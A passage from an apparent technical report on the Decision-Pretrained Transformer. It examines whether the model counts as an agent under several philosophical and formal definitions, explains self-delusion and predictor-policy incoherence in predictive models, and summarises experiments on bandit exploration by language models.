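They also differ when the labeller makes mistakes. If PPO had learned a roundabout route in some of the training rooms, a DPT trained on its labels would learn to take that route there, even if the record clearly showed a shorter one. The model with 30% second-best labels had this problem, and its penalty did not discourage it from pulling the second-best arm. Training on reward would discourage those pulls, because each one lowers the total reward, which the training is meant to increase.

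## Does the model count as an agent?

The answer depends partly on whether "the model" means the network alone or the running system. The network alone is a fixed function from a record to action probabilities. The running system also includes the program that carries out the network's predictions and a context that grows with each result. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) lists four common conditions for agency: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. But an observer can define the boundary and goal of even a thermostat in several ways.

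Under definitions based on behaviour, the running system counts as a limited kind of agent, but the network alone mostly does not. Definitions based on internal search or training history give less support for calling either one an agent. None of the works that propose these definitions discusses the DPT, so the verdicts and calculations below are this report's own application of them.

### Explaining behaviour by a goal

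The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes several ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance relies on its physical make-up and the laws of physics, while the intentional stance involves "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. On his account, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

The intentional stance works well for the running system. Someone who knows nothing about the weights can predict that it will try several arms in a new bandit and then stay with the best one. The network alone outputs only probabilities, so it has no actions to predict.

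The goal is harder to identify. Two of the earlier examples are hard to explain as the pursuit of reward, the obvious candidate, because they require different planning horizons. In the eleven-armed bandit, one arm pays almost nothing but reveals which of the others is best. A player who wanted reward and had at least two pulls left would start with that arm. The ideal predictor never pulls it, so if its goal were reward, it would have to care only about the next pull. But in the bandit where either A or B pays 1 and C always pays 0.9, a player who cared only about the next pull would choose C. The ideal predictor never pulls C and starts with A or B instead, which makes sense only for a player with more than five pulls left.

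The system's behavior better fits the goal of pulling the best arm on this pull, with no credit for coming close. This goal almost restates the training labels. A player with this goal would ignore both the revealing arm and arm C, and would always choose the arm most likely to be best. The running system sometimes tries a less likely arm, so the description has to allow for errors that become rarer as evidence accumulates.

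Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description. A device is described directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs. An agent is described by a function that it tries to maximise, and it takes a best action except for some proportion of mistakes. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + V),

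where G is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over a list of possible agents, and V is the same average over a list of possible devices.

Orseau and colleagues tested this approach on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions made its path more than 200 million times as probable as the agent descriptions did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its path about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions did. A system with fixed weights can still count as an agent under this approach. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is a shorter description of the network than its weights, which are a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

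For the DPT, the result depends heavily on which devices are on the list. Suppose the list contains only devices that pick an arm without regard to reward and stay with it. Such a device would settle on the best of five arms in a new bandit one time in five. The running DPT does settle on the best arm, so the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of an agent that wants the best arm. After it does this in three new bandits, the odds are 125 to 1.

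We can also consider a device that pulls each arm with the probability that it is best, given the record, and test the system on bandits with ten ordinary arms and one revealing arm. On the first pull, the device gives each ordinary arm a probability of 0.1. An agent that wants reward over the whole run starts with the revealing arm unless it makes a mistake, so if its error rate is ε, each ordinary arm has a probability of ε/10. If the system starts with an ordinary arm in each of twenty bandits, and every error rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the odds are 21 to 1 in favour of the device. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because its descriptions as an agent and as a device are about equally simple. The DPT seems to be a borderline case too, at least in bandits, where "samples from its posterior" is as short a description as "wants the best arm".

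### How goal-directed is it?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is optimising a particular utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, the more goal-directed those choices are towards that function.

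To get predictions from the hypothesis, they consider players of every level of skill and assume that each is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, such a player chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(β × U(a)), where U(a) is the expected utility of a and β measures how reliably the player picks better actions. The score is

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a) − ln(1/k)],

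where π_β(a) is the predicted probability of the action the system took, k is the number of available actions, and E averages over the system's behaviour. It measures how much better the goal predicts the choices than random guessing does.

In their example, a mouse can see whether cheese is to its left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best β gives this move the same 80% probability. The average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

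If the utility is the reward from the next pull, the ideal predictor for the two-armed bandit has a goal-directedness score of 0 on its first pull, when it has no evidence. On its second pull, it gives a probability of 0.8 to the arm that now looks better, whatever the first result was, and scores 0.19, the same as the mouse. After two results that favour the same arm, the probability is 0.94 and the score is 0.47. The predictor's goal-directedness can therefore rise from zero within one run while its weights stay fixed. In a five-armed bandit, a system that had settled on the best arm would get the maximum score of ln 5, or about 1.61 per pull.

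MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores 0 for any utility function it can't affect. If nobody carries out the network's predictions, the network therefore scores 0 for reward, however accurate it is. Only the running system can be goal-directed towards reward in this sense.

The score is the same whether the system pursues the utility or avoids it, so a DPT trained on labels marking the worst arm would score as high as the original. MacDermott and colleagues mention that multiplying by a plus or minus sign would distinguish the two cases, but leave the measure unsigned for simplicity.

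A low score can also reflect an easy task. In a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff, enlarging the goal from one square to four lowered the optimal policy's score from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well on an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. A single pull in a two-armed bandit can't provide much evidence either way. The score also describes behaviour only under the conditions tested. A DPT could score well for pursuing reward in ordinary bandits but badly when the rewards in its context are falsified.

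### Adapting when actions have different effects

Both approaches so far judge a system by what it does. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues' method could misclassify things that produce a good outcome by accident, such as a rock that is the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit meets this condition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

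On this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the learned policy generally is not, because its weights no longer change after training.

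The DPT network also fails the test, because it gives the same probabilities for the same record even if its actions would have different effects. The training process, including the labeller, passes, because different payoffs would have led to different labels and then to different weights.

The running system also meets the definition, at least within the range of its training tasks. Kenton and colleagues allow an agent to learn of a change through repeated trials, and they take its policy to be what it does once learning has settled. In bandits, a running DPT settles on whichever arm is best. The Dark Room experiment with shuffled actions matches the definition even more closely, because the goal stayed the same while the effects of the actions changed, and the DPT adjusted.

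The running system follows a single fixed rule from histories to actions, and this rule never adapts, but the same is true of any learning program whose code stays the same, including Thompson sampling. Whether the system counts as adapting therefore depends largely on what we call the policy. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar criticism of Kenton and colleagues' method, because whether it finds an agent in a causal model can depend on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms.

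The formal version of the definition also requires the system to stop adjusting its choices if they no longer affect anything, since an agent would then have no reason to adjust them. To test this, the program could ignore the network's choices, pull arms at random and add the results to the context. The DPT would still move its probability towards the best arm, as it did in training, when its outputs had no effects and the contexts came from other programs. By this standard, its pulls are not decisions aimed at reward.

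This failure is less damaging than it looks, because the context doesn't show that the program is overriding the network, and a person in the same position might also keep choosing carefully. RL², the network trained on reward, would probably fail as well, because nothing in its training discourages pointless adjustments. Kenton and colleagues' proof assumes agents that never change their behaviour without a reason, and few trained networks are likely to meet that condition.

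### Swapping the payoffs

The two-armed bandit is an easy way to test how far the adaptation extends. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The system plays for n pulls with A as the better arm, and then the experimenter swaps the payoffs without any signal.

Each result either multiplies or divides by 4 the odds that A is better. Before the swap, 80% of results favour A and 20% favour B, whichever arm the system pulls, so ten pulls multiply the odds by 4 a net six times on average. After the swap, ten pulls divide the odds by 4 a net six times on average. If the swap comes after n pulls, an ideal predictor trained on bandits that never change therefore needs about n more pulls to return to even odds.

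With n = 20, the evidence at the swap typically amounts to 12 factors of 4, or odds of about 17 million to 1 for A. Ten pulls later the odds are still about 4,000 to 1, and they become even about twenty pulls after the swap. Until shortly before then, the system pulls A almost every time, losing an average of 0.6 in reward per pull, or roughly 12 in total. If the swap came after 200 pulls of stable play, the loss would be roughly 120.

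Slow recovery does not show that the system lacks a goal. A player who wanted reward but wrongly believed that payoffs never change would interpret the record in the same way and would also stay with A. The delay does show that the ideal predictor adapts only to the kinds of variation in its training distribution. It can work out which arm is better because that differed between training tasks, but the payoffs never changed partway through a task.

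Different training tasks would remove most of the delay without changing the training objective. Suppose the payoffs have a 5% chance of swapping after every pull, and the label is the arm that is better at the time. The ideal predictor then never becomes more than about 93% confident in either arm. Two consecutive unrewarded pulls of A would lower its confidence in A from 93% to 75%, and then to 44%.

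The test also separates the two candidate systems, because recovery requires the program to keep adding results to the context. If the program stops doing so at the moment of the swap, the network keeps giving A the same high probability.

A trained DPT might recover faster or more slowly than the ideal predictor, since Chen and colleagues found that the order of pulls affects its output when it should not. Consistently faster recovery would be surprising, because the training data come from bandits that never change, where a recent result is no better as evidence than an old one.

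### Searching for good actions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Behaviour alone can't show whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only because a person searched for a design that would, and the cap isn't an optimizer because it does no searching itself. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is an optimizer in this sense.

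Playing a bandit well doesn't require internal search. A network could keep a count and an average for each arm and turn them into probabilities with a fixed formula. In Dark Room, it could compare its position with the goal's and move toward the goal without considering alternative routes. The running system does search in an everyday sense, because it tries arms and keeps the good ones. But this search consists of actual pulls, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition concerns search inside the system.

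The definition is also hard to apply when there are so few options. A network that scores each of five arms and favours the highest could count as searching a space of five options. But the score would be the arm's probability of being the correct label, so the objective it represents would not be reward.

The existing evidence doesn't settle whether a DPT is a mesa-optimizer. Nobody has shown that it is, and its behaviour gives little reason to think it must be. Fang and Rajan analysed a related network and found stored intermediate results instead of step-by-step planning, which is slight evidence against search. Hubinger and colleagues note that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective, so a DPT that isn't a mesa-optimizer could still be an agent in another sense.

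### Learning from consequences

The philosopher Patrick Butlin looks at how a system came to behave as it does. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning are not. The DPT was trained by supervised learning, so it clearly seems not to count as an agent on this view.

The argument starts from a theory by Fred Dretske. On this theory, a system's output is an action if an internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of its environment, the system has learned to produce the output when in that state, and it learned this partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets these conditions. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a network trained to label images, also meets them, although it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

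Butlin therefore adds that an agent must be capable of instrumental behaviour. This means producing outputs because they contribute to good performance over a whole episode, for example by leading to a state from which later rewards are available. Reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour because it passes credit for a reward back to the earlier actions that made it possible. AlexNet can't behave instrumentally, because its labels have no effect on which image comes next. Even if they did, AlexNet could not learn to exploit the effect, because its training compares each output only with the correct answer for that input.

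Both points apply to the DPT network during training. In the running system, outputs affect later inputs, but the weights come from training that didn't account for those effects. The ideal predictor neglects the revealing arm, as we would expect from this argument. On Butlin's account as it stands, neither candidate is an agent.

The Dark Room task makes the verdict harder to accept. Once the running system has found the goal, it crosses several unrewarded squares in the next episode to get back there. The training labels include those steps because they lead to later reward. When Lee and colleagues took the labels from PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO had learned to favour the steps for the same reason. One could answer that this learning took place in the labeller, so the labeller is the agent and the DPT is a model trained to imitate it.

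A more direct defence is that the system does a kind of learning from consequences when it finds the goal and then heads for it, storing what it learns in the context rather than in the weights. Unless learning requires changes to the weights, the running system behaves instrumentally when it moves towards a known goal, though it still doesn't act in order to gain information. Butlin's reasons for requiring learning don't obviously depend on where a system stores what it has learned, so the defence seems fairly strong for Dark Room.

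Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learning systems can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search ahead. To meet this more demanding standard, the DPT would need internal search of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe.

### Is there an objective answer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MacDermott and colleagues' measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has independently of that formal model.

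Their main argument is about how finely we describe goals. A mouse that heads for cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its path in a simple maze fits all three. Similarly, in a five-armed bandit, the DPT would make the same pulls whether its goal was reward, the arm with the highest average, or the arm the labeller would name. Other bandits can be used to distinguish these goals, as arm C does for reward and the best arm. But each test separates only the goals someone has thought to compare, and there is always a more detailed description that fits the results so far.

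Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are less troubling. They argue that the behavioural definition is too permissive because, in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. But they acknowledge in a footnote that every policy scores 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure in that case. A bandit whose arms all give the same reward would likewise provide no evidence of a goal.

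They also doubt that looking inside a network would help, because different networks can pursue the same goal with different internal mechanisms. In one experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a reason not to expect goals to have a standard internal signature, but it provides little evidence about whether researchers can read a particular network's beliefs from its activity as it runs.

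Rajcic and Søgaard propose running systems in realistic simulations and observing features such as persistence as conditions change, instead of measuring goals. The payoff swap is a small test of this kind, since its result is informative whether or not anyone calls the system an agent. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that existing measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions. This suggests that researchers who judge whether the DPT is an agent should report which goals and which boundary they assume. They already need to do so because definitions of agency differ.

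### Testing behaviour against internal beliefs

A system can have a goal and still fail to reach it because it is wrong about its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such cases in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by combining behavioural tests with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares towards a visible goal.

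The behavioural tests mostly favoured counting the model as an agent. The model chose worse moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it always succeeded. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

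The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity before the model started reasoning about its move. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Of the mistaken moves on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

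That figure should be compared with how often a wrong map would make a mistake look sensible by chance. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually shorten the route to a goal, so even a badly misplaced goal would make many mistakes look sensible. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than they fitted the reconstructed map, which suggests that the probe missed some of what the model had represented. When the researchers altered the model's activity, its choices changed only if they altered all layers at once. They therefore leave open whether the decoded information causes the model's actions.

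A similar test on the DPT would need a different probe. Ideally, the network already outputs its probability that each arm is best, so a probe for that belief would mostly reproduce the output and agree with the pulls almost automatically. A probe for each arm's expected reward, which the output does not show, would be more informative.

The bandit with arm C is a suitable setting if C's fixed payment varies between tasks but always stays below 1, the amount that one of A and B pays. Researchers could give the network a record with one pull of C and check whether its activity contains an accurate estimate of C's reward. If C pays 0.9, and the network represents this along with an average of 0.5 for each of A and B but still predicts A or B, that would be evidence that it doesn't choose by expected reward on the next pull, even when it has the relevant information. If the estimate is missing,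 the network may ignore C only because training gave it no use for the number.

In the payoff-swap test, the same probe could show whether the system keeps choosing A because its estimates are out of date or despite having updated them. The probe is easier to check in the DPT than in a language model, because researchers can calculate the correct estimate for any record. They could then alter the stored estimates for A and B and watch the next pulls. If the pulls follow the altered estimates, the network is using expected reward to choose, at least in bandits where the arm with the highest expected reward is also the one most likely to be best.

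## Why can a good predictor of agents act badly itself?

The DPT learns from labels computed by someone who knows the task. Models of behaviour more often learn from recordings, and predict what the recorded person or program did next. Even a perfect predictor of this kind can act badly when its predictions are used as actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two reasons for this, self-delusion and predictor-policy incoherence. A larger model or more recordings of the same sort would not remove either.

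### Self-delusion

Their example of self-delusion is a stock trader who knows, perhaps from a private source, whether a price is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before a rise, sells before a fall and always profits. The training data contain the trades and their results but not the private information. Half the records therefore read "buy, profit" and the other half "sell, profit".

A model trained on these records predicts the trader correctly. It gives buying and selling a probability of 0.5 each, and after either trade it gives a profit a probability of 1. Suppose a program carries out the model's predictions. It draws "buy" at random and adds this to the record. The model still gives a profit a probability of 1, although a random trade makes a profit only half the time. If the program used this number to decide how much to stake, it would bet everything on that trade.

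The trader's purchase was evidence about the market because the trader knew which way the market would go. The program's purchase is evidence of nothing, but the two look identical in the record. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace the error to the way the model updates its beliefs. After one action and its result, an ideal predictor of the recorded expert gives each possible task τ a probability proportional to

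P(τ) × P(action | τ) × P(result | action, τ).

The middle factor is right if the expert chose the action, but the correct calculation omits it if the model chose the action without knowing τ. In causal inference terms, the model should treat its own action as an intervention (something set from outside) rather than an observation.

Ortega and colleagues show how much this matters in a five-armed bandit. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25% of the time. The recorded expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model of this expert chooses the pulls and starts with arm 3. If it treats the pull as an observation, its odds of arm 3 being the best, relative to any other arm, rise sixfold. A failure then divides the odds by 3, leaving them at twice their starting value, while a payment triples them to 18 times that value. Every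 pull raises the model's confidence in the arm it chose, whatever the result. If the model instead treats the pull as an intervention, only the result changes the odds, tripling them after a payment and dividing them by 3 after a failure.

The researchers show three runs of twenty pulls for each method. When the model treated its pulls as observations, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of these it pulled arm 3 nineteen times for five rewards. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs. Six runs alone would be weak evidence, but their results match the arithmetic.

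*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) groups self-delusion with a familiar problem in self-driving cars. When a human driver brakes for a hazard, the brake light on the dashboard comes on. In the recordings, the driver usually keeps braking while the light is on, so an imitator may learn to brake whenever it sees the light. Then, once it brakes for any reason, the light comes on and cues it to keep braking.

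Self-delusion can arise only if the expert knew something that the record leaves out. If the record contains everything the expert used, the two ways of updating give the same answer. They differ only slightly when observations quickly reveal the hidden information, as a clear view of the road might.

### Predictor-policy incoherence

The second problem affects models that receive a goal along with the record, and it can occur even when nothing about the environment is hidden. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict actions from records that include the reward the player went on to earn. To use it, a program enters a high reward and carries out the action the model predicts. In effect, the model estimates what successful players did in the same situation.

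Douglas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. The best strategy is to choose three diamonds.

Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. One game in eight is a win with three diamonds, and one game in four is a win that started with a heart. So only a third of the wins started with a diamond. When conditioned on winning, the model opens with a diamond with probability 1/3 and with a heart with probability 2/3.

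If the model does open with a diamond, it always wins, because every recorded win from that position continues with two more diamonds. It usually avoids this opening because its predictions reflect the random players, who lost three out of four games after opening that way. Overall, the model wins 2/3 of its games, compared with 3/8 for the random players and 100% for the best strategy. Douglas and colleagues describe such a model as acting as if a less competent player will make its later moves, which makes it too cautious.

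Conditioning on success can also make a model reckless. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on the goal can give the model false information about the task. Suppose players choose between a sure 50 and a lottery ticket that pays 100 one time in a thousand. Everyone in the records who earned 100 bought the ticket, so when a program asks for a reward of 100, the model always buys the ticket, even though asking for 100 doesn't change the ticket's chance of winning.

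### Retraining on the model's own actions

Both problems come from training on other players' behaviour, so one possible remedy is to let the model act, record what happens and train it on the results. For the stock trader, one round is in principle enough to correct the model's estimate of its chance of making a profit. Its trades are unrelated to the market, so half of its purchases in the new records make a loss, and it learns to predict a profit with probability 0.5. But the new records don't supply the missing information, so the simulated trader still makes a profit only half the time.

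In the card game, retraining also improves play. In each round, the next model is trained only on the games the current model won. The first model opens with a diamond 1/3 of the time and wins all of those games, and it wins half of the games it opens with a heart. Half of its wins therefore start with a diamond, so the second model opens with a diamond half the time. The odds of opening with a diamond double each round, so the third model does so 2/3 of the time and the fourth 4/5 of the time.

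Douglas and colleagues prove a general version for games of fixed length with finitely many states and actions, in which the player either wins or loses at the end. If the original players sometimes took every action in every state, repeated retraining on wins converges to an optimal policy. In a game with a single move, the probability of an action after k rounds is proportional to

(original probability) × (chance of winning with that action)^k.

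Training in each round is still supervised, but only the wins are kept, so the results of the model's own outputs determine what it trains on. Together, the rounds select actions for their consequences. The final policy is therefore poor evidence of what a prediction objective produces alone.

In the experiments, retraining helped much less than it would in the limit. In one, a small transformer learned from experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five varied and only the experts knew their settings. Before retraining, the model was far too confident that flipping a switch had opened the lock. Training on its own attempts reduced a measure of this overconfidence from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, though a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time. Flipping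 each of the five unknown switches once tries only 6 of their 32 possible settings, which would open the lock 19% of the time. The retrained model therefore probably wasn't searching much more widely than before.

In the other experiment, a Decision Transformer learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and then played against random moves. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When conditioned on winning, the model averaged 0.71 in games where it moved first. Retraining it on 10,000 of its own games raised this to 0.82, and a second round raised it to 0.83. A perfect player would win almost every game against such an opponent. The model's predictions with and without the instruction to win differed slightly more after two rounds than at the start. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts that each round should improve play but that this difference should disappear only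 in the limit.

Convergence is also less certain when a model must learn many goals at once. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025), Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues study methods that tell the model which outcome to reach and in how many steps. These methods treat each recorded run as an example of how to reach the outcome it ended in, even if it got there by luck. They prove that repeated retraining leads to optimal policies when actions have fully predictable results, and to nearly optimal ones when results are only slightly random. With more randomness, a tiny change in the environment can abruptly change how often the model reaches its goals.

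### Why the DPT avoids these problems

The DPT needs no retraining on its own play partly because its contexts, unlike recordings of experts, are compliant. This means that whoever chose the recorded actions knew no more about the task τ than the record shows, so the factor P(action | τ) cancels out when the DPT infers the task. Treating a past action as an observation then gives the same answer as treating it as an intervention, so the DPT can use its own actions in the same way as anyone else's.

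The DPT's labels also come from the optimal policy, not the recorded player. In the card game, the label for the first card would be a diamond in every training example, however badly the recorded players continued, so a DPT would always open with a diamond.

Lee and colleagues tested what happens without compliance. They trained a second bandit model, DPT-Exp, on contexts in which the extra pulls went to the best arm instead of a random one. These extra pulls made up between 10% and 100% of the pulls in a context, and the labels and the number of examples stayed the same.

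Given fixed records from new bandits, DPT-Exp behaved less like Thompson sampling and more like the lower confidence bound method, which penalizes arms with few pulls. This fits its training data, where the expert probably avoided any arm with few pulls. DPT-Exp also chose better arms than the original when the test records contained expert play. Lee and colleagues attribute the change to the loss of compliance, since the extra pulls reflect private knowledge of the task.

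Other players had produced the records in these tests, so the number of times each arm was pulled could be real evidence of which arm was best. If DPT-Exp produced its own record, it would be open to self-delusion. In its training contexts, the best arm gets 64% of the pulls on average and each other arm gets 9%. Suppose an ideal version of DPT-Exp starts with an empty record and happens to pull arm 4. Before it considers the reward, this random pull raises its probability that arm 4 is best from 0.2 to 0.64. If the reward is a mediocre 0.5, the probability is still about 0.57. For an ideal version of the original DPT, the probability after the same pull and reward would be about 0.16.

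More pulls could make the error worse. Suppose arm 4 averages 0.5. Even a perfect estimate of that average would leave a 1 in 16 chance that it is the best of the five arms, because the other four could all be lower. The rewards from arm 4 can therefore lower the model's confidence only so far, while its own pulls keep adding false evidence that the arm is best. If the training contexts aren't compliant, the model could settle permanently on a mediocre arm, even though its labels always named the best one.

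The DPT's labels don't rule out every mismatch between a model's early and later moves either. In a two-card game, for example, suppose that opening with a heart wins 90% of the time. Opening with a diamond always wins if the second card matches a hidden suit and always loses otherwise. The hidden suit is equally likely to be hearts or diamonds and stays the same from game to game. A labeller who knows the suit always opens with a diamond, so the ideal DPT does too. But the DPT then has to guess the second card, so it wins only half of its first games. It opens as if someone who knows the task will make its later moves, which is the opposite of the mistake in the three-card game. This affects only the first game, because the result reveals the suit.

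Lee and colleagues' theory even uses something like self-delusion. The modified DPT that their theorem covers treats its own earlier steps in an episode as an informed player's choices, which keeps the player in the corridor walking in one direction. This false certainty does no lasting harm, because the steps go into the context as ordinary records at the end of the episode.

### The Bayesian control rule

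The idea of treating one's own actions as interventions predates the transformer. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) imagine a designer who has a suitable controller for each of several environments but doesn't know which environment the system will face. They look for the single controller that is closest on average, in KL divergence, to the right one.

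A system that only watches can use ordinary Bayesian prediction. If it also acts, the same formula makes it treat its own choices as evidence about the world. Ortega and Braun compare choosing an action to drawing a simulated data point from one's own model. A statistician who does this would not count the point as new evidence about the world. If she sends it to the source of her data and gets a reply that depends on it, she learns only from the reply.

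Their solution is the Bayesian control rule, which *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) also presents more briefly. The system starts with a prior over environments and updates it only on observations, given the actions that preceded them. It then samples an environment from the posterior and acts as the controller for that environment would. If each controller is optimal for its environment, this is posterior sampling, so the rule describes how an ideal DPT plays bandits.

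Ortega and Braun prove that the system's behaviour converges to that of the right controller under certain conditions, but not in general. For example, two environments may differ only in a region that takes a long time to reach. A system that keeps switching controllers may never get there, much as the original DPT wanders in the corridor.

The rule needs an explicit list of environments, and its calculations are often intractable. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how to train a network to approximate it instead. The procedure draws a task at random and hides it from the network. At each step, the network gives a probability for each action, and a program samples an action from those probabilities and feeds the result back. The network is penalized more when it gives less probability to the action that an expert who knows the task would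 take. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network should behave like Thompson sampling.

This method is very close to the DPT and appeared four years earlier, but Lee and colleagues do not cite the report. Both methods have the hidden task, the informed labels, the logarithmic penalty and the link to Thompson sampling. The report also notes that the method works only if the optimal policy for each training task is available, a limitation the DPT shares. It warns that behaviour can become unstable if beliefs change at every step, and suggests updating them after each episode.

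The 2019 procedure and the DPT differ mainly in where their contexts come from. In the 2019 procedure, the network's own choices produce every training record, so training conditions match those in use, but the network's outputs affect what it trains on. The DPT learns from a fixed set of records made by other programs. This can work because, as Lee and colleagues proved, all compliant sources with the same coverage lead to the same ideal predictor. Wang and colleagues later proposed mixed training, which lies between the two.

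*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* gives an algorithm and a derivation, but the only trained network it shows predicts coin tosses. The principle predates 2023, but most of the evidence that it works in practice came from Lee and colleagues' experiments that year.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega and colleagues call the 2019 style of training counterfactual teaching, because the penalty depends on what the expert would have done after the network's own actions. They argue that recordings of experts can't, in general, replace a live expert. If the network's action differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording may begin with the network's action, but it may come from a different hidden task. Even having every possible recording wouldn't help without some assumption about what the experts knew.

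The DPT avoids this problem because its experimenters know every training task and can compute the right label for any record. That doesn't solve the problem for ordinary text, which has no such labeller and whose writers often knew things they didn't write down. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a language model guessing that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper. In the training data, a writer who named a paper's author usually knew who it was. The model may therefore treat its own guess as evidence and repeat the name with growing confidence.

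## Do language models explore and pursue reward in context?

Claim 4 is that the DPT's behaviour would also arise from predicting ordinary human text. Testing this directly requires a base model, which is trained only to predict text. The main experiments on exploration instead used models that developers had trained further to follow instructions or to reason at length, often with reinforcement learning. Whether such a model explores well or badly, the later training may be the reason.

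### GPT-4 and the five buttons

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested chat-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B on bandit problems in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* In the main test, the model chose among five buttons for 100 rounds. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. Before each choice, the model received a description of the problem and the record so far.

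The researchers varied five features of the prompt, which gave 32 designs. They presented the options as buttons or as advertisements, and included or left out a hint about the need to explore. The prompt listed every past round or gave only the number of times each option was chosen and its average reward. The model had to choose one option or give a probability for each, with written reasoning either allowed or forbidden. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls randomness. At 0 the model always gives its most probable output, and at 1 a program samples from the model's probabilities.

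The only combination that explored reliably was GPT-4 at temperature 0 with the hint, the summarised record and written reasoning. In 3% of its 40 runs, each 200 rounds long, it never pressed the best button in the second half. The same happened in 2% of runs for UCB and 47% for a greedy player. GPT-4's rate rose to 12% when the prompt listed the rounds instead of summarising them.

Most other combinations settled on a button too early. In five of ten 100-round runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. The problem didn't show in total reward at first, because the runs that happened to find the best button stayed with it almost from the start. Median reward was even higher than Thompson sampling's. Over 500 rounds, GPT-4's reward fell well below Thompson sampling's, and in more than 60% of the runs it chose the best button only a few times.

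A few combinations failed in the opposite way. When GPT-4 output a probability for each button and a program sampled from those probabilities, GPT-4 never stopped pressing the best button, but it kept pressing all five at fairly similar rates.

The DPT explores because a program samples from its probabilities. GPT-4 had no such sampling at temperature 0, but adding it helped little. At temperature 1, the plain prompt still led to the same failure in four runs out of ten. GPT-4's output probabilities were apparently too concentrated to keep it exploring, while the probabilities it stated on request were too even. In the successful combination, a program gave GPT-4 the counts and averages that the DPT's network has to compute itself.

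### Greedy play and how training changes it
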